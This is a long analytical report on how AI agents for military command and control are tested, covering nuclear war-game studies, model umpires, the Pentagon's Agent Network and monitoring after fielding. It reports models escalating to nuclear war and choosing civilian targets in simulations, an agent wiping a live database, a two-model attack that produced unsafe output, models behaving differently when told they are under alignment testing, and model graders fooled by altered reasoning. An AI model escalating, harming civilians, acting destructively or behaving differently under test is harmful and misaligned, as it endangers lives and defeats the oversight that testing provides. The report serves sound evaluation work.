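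The rule also gives a losing player the usual incentive to risk everything on the last turn, so the games are weaker evidence of what GPT-5.2 would recommend in a real crisis. They are still a warning, because a commander could also give an agent an objective that ignores what happens the next day.

Accidents also make the record harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised the level of attack it had chosen (950 in one game, 725 in the other). Payne describes the second case as a model exploiting its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2 had signalled 725 on that turn, the same level it chose, so the accident caused the mismatch between its signal and the attack.

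The forecasts are probably the most useful data for a tester, because each one can be checked against the opponent's actual choice. Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 underestimated escalation by 43 points on average. These averages don't show the most important errors, which came when a restrained opponent suddenly escalated. Because the models gave their confidence in words, nobody can calculate their calibration in the sense used earlier.

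Payne expected newer models to replace these three shortly, and by December 2026 they had, so the win rates are out of date. Testers still need to vary the deadline, because they cannot tell in advance whether a newer model has the same weakness.

### Earlier games and a way to calm the players

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulated war-games. In each simulation, one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. A language model also updated the state of the world after each day. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

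That study had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues (2024) included them in *Human vs. Machine*, in which 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China and language models simulated the same teams. The models' responses were broadly similar to the experts' but tended to be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' behavior.

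The experts are a useful baseline but not ground truth, because they were also playing a game and might have acted differently in a real crisis.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to reduce the escalation without retraining the model. They reran part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each change. One change lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Another added a short instruction to think privately before acting, either about balancing risks and objectives or about de-escalation.

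| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh risks and objectives | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. The eight countries took a total of about six nuclear actions across all ten runs with the original instructions, and none with the de-escalation instruction.

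These are large effects for very little work. But a low temperature mainly makes a model stick to its most likely answer. It made Mistral escalate less because Mistral's most likely answers were fairly mild, and it could make a model escalate more if that model's most likely answer was to strike. The strongest instruction came close to telling the model to de-escalate, so the result shows that the model followed the instruction but doesn't show good judgement. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a country could have scored very well after giving up everything it was supposed to defend.

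They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Ten runs of one small model are weak evidence for that. The researchers Matlin and Riedl want a safety case first, which the next section discusses.

### Is it the model or the game?

League and Dawson (2026) expected to see escalation but had trouble producing it. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute into a military crisis and had language models play both. The models set their own aims, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

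League and Dawson suggest that escalation is "a function of game objectives, not model disposition". They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that contains a lot of coercion and deterrence theory but little about de-escalation. League and Dawson acknowledge that "just a few runs each" are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If every game had an even chance of ending in war, three peaceful games in a row would still happen one time in eight. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's models had a goal, and they chose actions from a fixed menu instead of writing their own moves. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

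Payne's results suggest that both the model and the scenario affect how players behave. In one scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini climbed to 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went above 125. The rules and the menu were the same, so the choice of model seems to have mattered. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario changed. Wording can matter too. In one scenario, Payne told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage.

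Testers could have the same models play four versions of one crisis, with or without an assigned goal and with either a menu of moves or free-form moves. If a goal raised the share of games with nuclear use from 30 to 70 per cent, testers would need about two dozen games with a goal and two dozen without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Running that many games would be very expensive with human teams, but it is a small programme with models.

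League and Dawson's result is already useful to anyone testing a decision system. A headquarters would give a real agent an objective, so a test in which the agent sets its own aims could make it look much safer than it would be in service.

### The Marine Corps tournament

Unlike these games, the US Marine Corps' planned "Mindgame" tournament would have people play against AI. The Corps announced it in an official message in October 2026. The games would run online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 and involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play.

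A company called Strategy Robot built the machine opponent. In its message, the Marine Corps attributes the opponent's play to strategic reasoning and computational game theory, and does not describe it as a language model. The language model is in a separate review tool, which players can question after a game about their strengths and weaknesses. The tournament therefore cannot settle whether language models escalate or plan badly, although it may show how people respond to a capable software opponent.

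There are no results yet, and any win rate will need careful interpretation. The organisers select the players from volunteers. Players who use the review tool should improve over time, so the machine may face stronger opponents in March than in December. The organisers could allow for this by reporting results by date and by each player's number of previous games.

A win rate also doesn't separate a player's beliefs from its decisions. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests them separately, with 424 questions about the situation, 420 about the opponent and 364 about what to do. The questions use positions from replays of war-games on MiaoSuan, a Chinese platform where people and programs compete. On the questions about the situation, human volunteers scored 79.9 and the best model 58.2. The gap was widest on judging the position as a whole, where people scored 85.9 and no model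 scored above 37.5. These scores are out of date, because they come from mid-2025 models reading images of a map, but testers could ask tournament players the same kinds of question at fixed points in each game.

### When a model is the umpire

Payne could use formulas to settle each turn because his players chose moves from a menu. If players write their own moves, as League and Dawson's did, an umpire has to decide what each move achieves. A language model can do this quickly, but it adds a source of error.

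*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much such rulings change when the umpire is replaced or given different instructions. It used material from an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players, including the investigators and a regulator, followed scripts. For each action, the player stated the chance of success and listed points for and against. The umpire turned these into a target for a 20-sided die.

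Under the exercise's rulebook, the target was:

difficulty = (100 − stated percentage) / 5 + 1

The umpire then added a modifier to the roll, mostly the number of points in favour minus the number against. In Epstein's example, a player claims 60 per cent, which gives a difficulty of 9, and has a modifier of +2. The player rolls a 10, which the modifier raises to 12, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling on the same action without the rulebook, set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the same roll fails.

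Epstein replayed 378 actions from nine games and kept every die roll the same, so any change in outcome came from the umpire. He compared four methods. In the first, the rulebook decided alone. In the second, which he calls Semi-Rigid, a model started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it. In the third, which he calls Free, a model set the number by itself. In the fourth, a panel of four models from different developers ruled, and the median of their views was the result. This produced 2,268 replayed rulings. He then had individual models rule on the same actions again, adding 2,194 repeats.

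The table gives the share of outcomes that changed:

| Method | Claude Opus 5, run again | Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | One model replaced by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Rigid | 2.9% | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| Free | 15.9% | 13.5% | 17.5% |

Under the Free method, the same model's rulings conflicted on about one outcome in seven (a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6 for Opus, against 0.9 under Semi-Rigid). Replacing it with another company's model increased disagreement only slightly. Epstein puts the real difference between the two models at about 3 percentage points under either method, and nine games are too few to confirm it. An organiser who wants steadier rulings should therefore consider the umpire's instructions before considering which model to use.

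These percentages understate how far the rulings departed from the rulebook. In the example, the rulebook required a roll of at least 7, a 70 per cent chance, and Gemini required at least 12, a 45 per cent chance. Only five of the 20 possible rolls, 7 to 11, give different outcomes, so the outcome would be the same three times out of four despite the 25-point drop in the chance of success.

The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, changing 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the number of successes rose by only eight. An organiser who checked the umpire by its overall success rate would probably have missed these reversals.

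Inconsistent umpiring can change which of two decision agents ranks higher. Suppose a Free umpire passes 30 of agent A's 40 moves and 27 of agent B's. Running the same umpire again would change about six outcomes for each agent, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, which could easily erase A's lead of three. Testers should have every move judged several times before they rank the agents.

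A game's conclusions can also depend on very few rulings. The original exercise's finding that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work rested on 15 rulings across the nine games. The agents did so in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed whenever Epstein ran a model umpire again. Another finding rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every umpire's first run, though in one repeat it held in only eight. A military game in which an agent "won" because one strike on a headquarters succeeded would be closer to the 15-ruling case.

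Disagreement among the panel's umpires did not help identify doubtful rulings. Its correlation with departures from the rulebook was only 0.02, although Epstein had expected the umpires to disagree most on those actions. The umpires could also answer that they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Epstein used an exercise and software from the Long Game Project, a consultancy he founded that designs and runs war-games. He declares that the consultancy could profit if more people adopted these methods. Outsiders should therefore repeat the work, although the main result, that a model's rulings vary less when it is tied to a rulebook, is hardly surprising and does not make any product look better. The larger limitation is that the study measures how consistent the rulings were but not how accurate, because the exercise has no right answers and no human umpires ruled on the same actions.

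### Thousands of runs, or people with grudges

The best argument for using language models as players is that experimenters can change one feature of a game and hold the rest constant. Chupilkin ran 320 games this way. Adding a third agent raised the share that ended in conflict from 65 to 81 per cent, and letting two agents exchange public messages lowered it to 42.5 per cent. League and Dawson point out that when people play, their backgrounds, their mood on the day and the umpires also vary, and no budget would cover enough games to average out these differences.

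James Moorhouse, a war-gaming practitioner, proposes in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that models play a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions and enemy choices, and that people then play a few games on the branches that mattered most. He warns that models produce rulings that sound right but are wrong, so someone experienced still has to check them.

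Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models can ever replace people in matrix games, in which players argue for what their moves should achieve. She argues that models miss "how weird people are". A human player may hold a grudge against the organiser or like another player. People also forget things, in patterns that nobody knows how to copy, while a model draws on far more information than even a well-read official. She thinks people play with survival in mind, whereas a model works towards whatever goal it has been set. She also doubts that a model would reliably keep a secret.

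Some of her argument is open to question. Rubel saw human players take risks in games that they would not take with lives at stake, so people do not always play for survival either. Testers can also measure whether a model keeps a secret. But the finding that "pacifists" and "sociopaths" played alike supports her main point, and so do Payne's games. His three models made about 650 choices in total without one concession. Another thousand games with the same models might contain hardly any concessions, and an analyst could easily conclude that opponents never give way under pressure.

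How much this matters depends on what the game is for. If an army wants to know how a foreign government would react, models that lack human oddness are poor substitutes for people. If it wants to test a language model that it plans to use as an adviser, the model has to be in the game. The opponents then need to behave as oddly as people do, because an agent that has practised only against models may never have met an opponent like the power-station manager at Nasiriyah in 1991, who shut down his own plant before bombing forced him to.

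Testers could find out which moves models miss by having people play one side of a scenario in 20 games and models play the same side in 1,000, then listing the moves that only the people made. If an experienced umpire considered several of those moves plausible and damaging, the agent being tested should face them before anyone relied on its results against model opponents.

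## From test results to a decision to field

On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War, the government's current name for the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the programme with three regional military commands. The programme builds on software from Palantir, whose earlier work underpins the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and from a newer company, Lumbra.

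The department promises usable capabilities "on aggressive timelines" and "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Its announcement contains no test results and does not specify who will run the tests, what the agents must achieve to pass, or what result would stop the programme.

Officials stress that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. That limit is important, but a commander can choose only from what the agents present. Suppose the agents read 5,000 reports overnight and offer three options, but overlook the one report that mattered. The commander may then choose sensibly among three bad options, and a test that scored only that choice would miss the agents' error.

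Other Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents, an official told Defense One (2026). Companies that deployed agents early have had trouble, and one company's agent wiped a live database.

### Which rules apply

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, applies only to weapon systems. Based on the Pentagon's description of Agent Network, the directive would probably cover it only if it became part of a weapon system, for example by ranking targets for the weapon's operator. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, which could change this.

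The Pentagon's test manuals cover more than weapons. The 2024 manual on simulation would apply if testers wanted to use simulated results as evidence in an operational test, and they would need to have the simulation accredited for that use. A companion manual covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In April 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which now runs Agent Network, published guidance on testing AI after engineers have connected it to other systems. It is unclear how much of this binds Agent Network, or whether anyone outside that office will check the results.

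Legal review is a separate requirement. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons. It is also hard to say whether these requirements cover a planning agent, because it does not itself destroy anything, though one could argue that letting software propose targets is a new method of warfare.

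A reviewer who accepted that argument would need evidence about how the agent treats civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is a proof of concept for gathering it. In its simulations, the language model LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per run, against 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Armed forces choosing between the two models would therefore also be choosing between different legal risks, perhaps without realizing it. Both models are now old, and a lawyer would need more than an average because Article 36 covers use in "some or all circumstances". An agent that behaved well in nine kinds of operation and unlawfully in a tenth might need a restriction on the tenth, however good its average.

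The official announcement of Agent Network does not mention Ender's Foundry, the department's project for AI-aided simulation. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* summarizes the department's January 2026 AI strategy. The summary lists faster development of AI-aided simulation as a separate aim from battle management and gives it no role in testing the department's agents. Ender's Foundry looks like a natural place to test Agent Network and may still be used for that, but it can't yet be counted as part of the promised testing.

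### Why a passed test may not support the claim

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the weak part of an assurance case for a system like Agent Network is the argument connecting the evidence to the claims. Testers may collect plenty of evidence and follow every procedure, and still have no good reason to expect the system to behave in the field as it did in tests.

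The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. For each practice they worked out what it takes for granted about the system under test. They ended up with eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken:

| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort its possible behaviour into classes and sample from each | It constructs new actions while it runs |
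| They know what kinds of input it will get | It chooses its own sources |
| They know which systems it connects to | It gains tools or helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step shapes the next, and memory can carry over |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes without any new software |
| Its objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
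| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free-form text that nobody specified |
| An operator can understand it and step in | It changes, or acts too fast to follow |

One of their scenarios illustrates the first assumption. An agent that manages forces proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and also proposes moving the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers following a conventional plan would class both as unit reassignments and might sample only the harmless one. They would need to classify the moves by their consequences, but those depend on the rest of the operation at that hour.

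An agent is more likely to fail on a long task. If each of 40 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and a single mistake spoils the result, the agent succeeds only about 67 per cent of the time (0.99⁴⁰). That calculation treats mistakes as independent, but an agent that misreads a report at step 3 will build the next 37 steps on the misreading. An agent may also break a rule along the way and still produce a plan that looks fine. Testers therefore have to examine the whole sequence of actions, which takes far more work than marking the final answer.

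Testing agents separately can also miss faults that arise when they work together. Richard and colleagues describe a planner that delegates supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the three plans assume different positions for the same forces. Richard and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker who combined two apparently safe models obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone had complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and no military system, so its figures do not apply here, but military systems probably also need to be tested as a whole.

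Richard and colleagues mostly inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents themselves. They could read only public documents, and classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the problems. Their work is a strong reason to ask Agent Network's testers how they justify each assumption, but it is not evidence that the programme will fail.

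### An agent whose memory changes after the test

In another of their scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships around a naval task group. It carries information from one watch to the next so the relieving officer does not have to start again.

Suppose an agent passes all its tests in May. One night in July it receives a faint radar contact near an enemy port, infers that it is a patrol boat, and saves "patrol boat" to its memory. The next watch officer sees the label without the reasoning behind it. When a second faint contact appears beside the first, the agent treats the first as a confirmed patrol boat and infers that a patrol is forming. By the third watch the tactical picture shows an enemy patrol, although the only direct evidence is two faint contacts that could be fishing boats.

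Configuration records still list the software version that passed in May, so no rule requires a new test, yet the agent now interprets the same radar contacts differently. Engineers could restore the tested condition by erasing the agent's memory at the end of every watch, but this would also remove the feature that made the agent useful.

A better precaution is to label each item when the agent saves it, recording its source and whether it is an observation or an inference. Testers can then change one item at a time and hold the rest constant. If the agent no longer reports an enemy patrol after they delete "patrol boat", they have found the cause. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the labels months later, so the system has to record them from the start. Richard and colleagues suspect that few working systems do.

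Testers could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was in May and regularly give it a sample of the fielded agent's live inputs. If the two agents' outputs increasingly differed, that would show that accumulated memory was changing the fielded agent's behaviour, but not which agent was right. An officer would still have to review the cases where the outputs differ, because the fielded agent may have learned something true about local shipping since May.

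A false report is harder to correct than to find. By the time someone deletes an agent's false report of a patrol boat, the agent may have summarized it for headquarters, and another agent may have moved a helicopter because of it. The correction has to reach everything derived from the error quickly enough to matter. A tester can measure this by planting a false contact, withdrawing it after an hour, and timing how long any plan continues to depend on it.

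### What a thousand clean runs are worth

Now suppose that an agent completes 1,000 simulated missions without a serious failure. Its true failure rate might still be above zero, because a rare failure could simply not have come up. If the runs are independent and the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the usual 95 per cent upper bound:

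upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent.

Testers rarely write a new scenario for every run. To get 1,000 runs, they might write ten scenarios and run each 100 times, with different random numbers for the weather or the accuracy of the weapons. If an agent handles one run of a scenario correctly, it will probably handle the next run of that scenario too, so the second run adds less information than a run of a new scenario would. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors of this kind make results look more certain than they are.

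Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same scenario, the results are worth about as much as this number of independent runs:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 33, independent runs. Putting 33 into the first formula gives an upper bound of about 9 per cent, roughly 30 times the earlier bound.

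| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 | 8.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 | 8.6% |

All four rows assume no failures and a correlation of 0.3. Running the same ten scenarios ten times as often barely changes the bound, whereas spreading the original 1,000 runs over 100 scenarios cuts it to about an eighth. Computer time is cheap and good scenarios take experts weeks to write, so testers will be tempted to add runs instead of scenarios.

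The 9 per cent is a rough figure. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and testers cannot check it using a test with no failures, because every run had the same result. The rule of thumb also describes how much an average varies, which is not quite the same as the chance of seeing no failures. If the failure rate varies between scenarios according to a beta distribution, a common choice for this kind of problem, the same correlation gives a bound of about 3 per cent. An honest test report would give the bounds under several such assumptions, all of them far higher than 0.3 per cent.

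These bounds apply only to the population of situations from which the testers drew the scenarios, and only if the draw was fair. If all ten scenarios were air campaigns over desert, the bounds place no limit on the agent's failure rate in a naval war among islands.

Suppose that 80 per cent of an agent's work in the next war will resemble the scenarios and 20 per cent will not, though this split is itself a guess. With the 9 per cent bound for the familiar work and no information about the rest, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 100, or about 27 per cent. With the 0.3 per cent bound, it could still be about 20 per cent. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the unfamiliar work, and more runs in the desert would not reduce it.

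The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is doubtful for models that can tell when they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that telling models they were in an alignment test changed their judgements about war and reduced the weight they gave to military and economic costs.

### Claims narrow enough to support

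Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable for command and control". They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature, and they propose ten. Three are about specifying what the agent may do, three about changes over time, and four about groups of agents.

One possible conclusion from testing is that the agent is trustworthy in a stated role and setting. Developers of driverless cars define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, and test within those limits. An armed force could likewise approve an agent to recommend movements of supply units in one region, using eight named data sources, and withdraw approval if any of these changed. This is harder in war than in driving, because an enemy who knew the approved conditions would have good reason to force the agent outside them.

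Another narrow claim concerns actions that software can block. Engineers write a rule such as "no order may move a screening unit without a named officer's approval", and a separate checker examines each command before the system carries it out. Testers then need to show only that the checker catches forbidden orders, without predicting every plan the agent might invent. This is probably the most useful of the ten proposals, because the evidence no longer depends on the agent's judgement. It works for rules precise enough to write down, but "do not endanger the main attack" is too vague for a checker. Even with the screening unit protected, the agent could endanger the attack by moving another unit that nobody had thought to protect.

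The researchers also want testers to measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between identical runs. Without that measurement, testers can't tell whether a change in behaviour after an update was caused by the update or is ordinary variation. The researchers cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs. A team that adopted one of those seven because of its published result may have gained nothing.

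Using a language model to grade the agent's actions would make this testing cheaper, but the graders need testing too. In studies that Richard and colleagues cite, rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning changed the verdicts, and altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use such graders to find runs that need closer review, but not to certify a system.

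Buyers also have little to compare test results with. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that proper benchmarking studies are rare in national security and proposes a shared set of military tests. Shared tests would let a buyer compare two agents on the same problems. Developers could also train their agents for those tests, so the organisers would have to keep some of the problems secret and replace them often.

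### War-games as stress tests

Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no war-game using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. In the open-ended games they discuss, a model can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. A mistaken idea about war can therefore lead the model to choose a bad move and also to rule that the move succeeds.

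They name five ways in which such games can fail. The table gives an invented example of what each name suggests:

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A staff presents a plan it already favoured as the finding of a game |
| Adjudication opacity | The umpire rules that a blockade has failed, and nobody can establish why |
| Role collapse | A model playing an enemy general starts to reason like a neutral analyst |
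| Escalation-through-adjudication | The umpire describes a limited strike as a catastrophe, and the players respond to a catastrophe |
| Failure of strategic imagination | No player ever offers a concession, so the plan has no answer to one |

Matlin and Riedl do think these games are useful today for stress-testing the language-model agents that might influence real decisions. This is consistent, because a failure is stronger evidence than a success. If an agent fires a nuclear weapon in one game out of 50, it is false that it never would, at least in games like that one. An agent that fires none in 50 games may have faced a timid opponent or a lenient umpire. A game can therefore give good grounds for rejecting or restricting an agent even when a clean result would not justify approving it.

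A failure in a badly designed game can also mislead testers. An agent might escalate only because the scoring rule rewarded escalation, as may have happened in Payne's nuclear games. Before rejecting an agent, testers should check whether it does the same thing under different rules.

The best reply to Matlin and Riedl is that commanders have to plan somehow, and human staffs have no safety case either. Staffs miscounted Iraqi tanks and Scud launchers in 1991, and about half of the crews' plans in the September DASH run were not viable. Nobody requires a headquarters to prove that its officers will not make such mistakes. If an agent would make fewer of them, each month spent on its assurance case prolongs the avoidable ones, and in a war some of those mistakes would kill people. An agent is also easier to test than a staff, because experimenters can rerun a crisis with one detail changed,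 as League and Dawson did in War on the Rocks, while human players remember the previous game.

The reply is a strong answer to anyone who wants proof of safety before any use, but a weaker one to a request for stated claims and evidence, because it depends on a comparison that somebody has to make. Suppose a staff makes a serious mistake in 6 per cent of missions and an agent has had no failures in ten scenarios of 100 runs each. By the rule of thumb above, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 9 per cent, which does not yet show that the agent is better. Five more scenarios without a failure would bring the bound just below 6 per cent. That is a modest delay, though the staff would have to face the same 15 scenarios for a fair comparison.

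Average error rates also don't show whether mistakes happen together. Ten headquarters that use the same model may all overlook the same report on the same night, whereas ten with different officers will tend to make different mistakes, and one may catch another's. An armed force could accept a slightly higher error rate in exchange for mistakes that do not all happen together, or buy agents built on different models.

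Armed forces can also gather evidence through a shadow trial, without waiting or fully committing to the agent. The agent receives the same live information as the staff and records its recommendations, but nobody acts on them. The trial places almost no burden on the commander and uses real reports instead of simulated ones. It does not show how officers behave once they rely on the agent, or how an enemy responds to its plans, so a limited period of supervised use would still have to follow.

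### Monitoring after fielding

Some evidence can come only from service, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision that the responsible authority makes repeatedly. An approval would have an expiry date, a named owner for each remaining uncertainty, and a list of events that reopen the decision. Medical regulation offers a partial model. The US Food and Drug Administration lets device makers get advance approval for a defined range of later changes, and anything beyond that range needs a new review.

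Monitoring starts with a record of which sources the agent normally consults, how often it asks for approval and how much its plans vary. Software then compares recent behaviour with that record and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. The monitor needs a fixed reference from the original tests as well as a recent one, because comparing each month only with the one before can miss a gradual decline. An alarm set to sound when accuracy falls five percentage points in a month would not sound if accuracy fell four points a month, from 95 per cent to 71 per cent over half a year.

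An alarm can go off when nothing is wrong. If an agent moves reconnaissance aircraft from the north to the south, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wanted, and the order looks the same in both cases. Engineers can use the log to find which reports and memories the agent used, but somebody who knows the commander's intention has to judge the change. Richard and colleagues found no settled test for telling a correct response from a misunderstanding.

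The officers need monitoring too. The Department of War has given an assurance that commanders remain in charge, but this does not show how often they use their authority. If officers approve 99 per cent of an agent's recommendations, the agent may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking. Recording each rejection and the reason for it would help to distinguish between these explanations. Testers can plant faults to check human reviewers before fielding, and doing the same in later exercises would also help, if commanders allowed it.

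### Evidence from the 2026 Iran war

A war gives the most direct check on whether test results predicted performance. For the 2026 Iran war, an analyst would need a system's test scores from before the fighting, its recommendations during the war, the information it had at the time, and a reliable account of the actual situation. It is unclear whether any public record from the war contains all four for any system. Counts of targets struck, or the speed of the strikes, would not be enough, because a system can propose wrong targets quickly.

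Even a fairly full record could mislead, because investigators learn most about the places that aircraft bombed. Suppose that an agent proposed 500 targets, officers approved 300, and later inspection confirmed that 270 of those were military. The resulting figure of 90 per cent describes the agent and the officers together, and leaves out the 200 targets that the officers rejected. If only 100 of the rejected targets were military, the agent was right about 370 of its 500 proposals, or 74 per cent. A force that removed the officers on the strength of the 90 per cent figure would be overestimating the agent's accuracy without them.

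Independent checking can also take years, as it did with the F-117's hit rate, which GAO disputed only in 1997. Armed forces could make a later comparison possible by logging every report an agent receives and every answer it gets from other systems, so that analysts can rerun a decision without the live network. Analysts would also need a copy of the agent's memory from the time of the decision, because the software version alone would only let them rebuild the agent as it was when it passed the tests.
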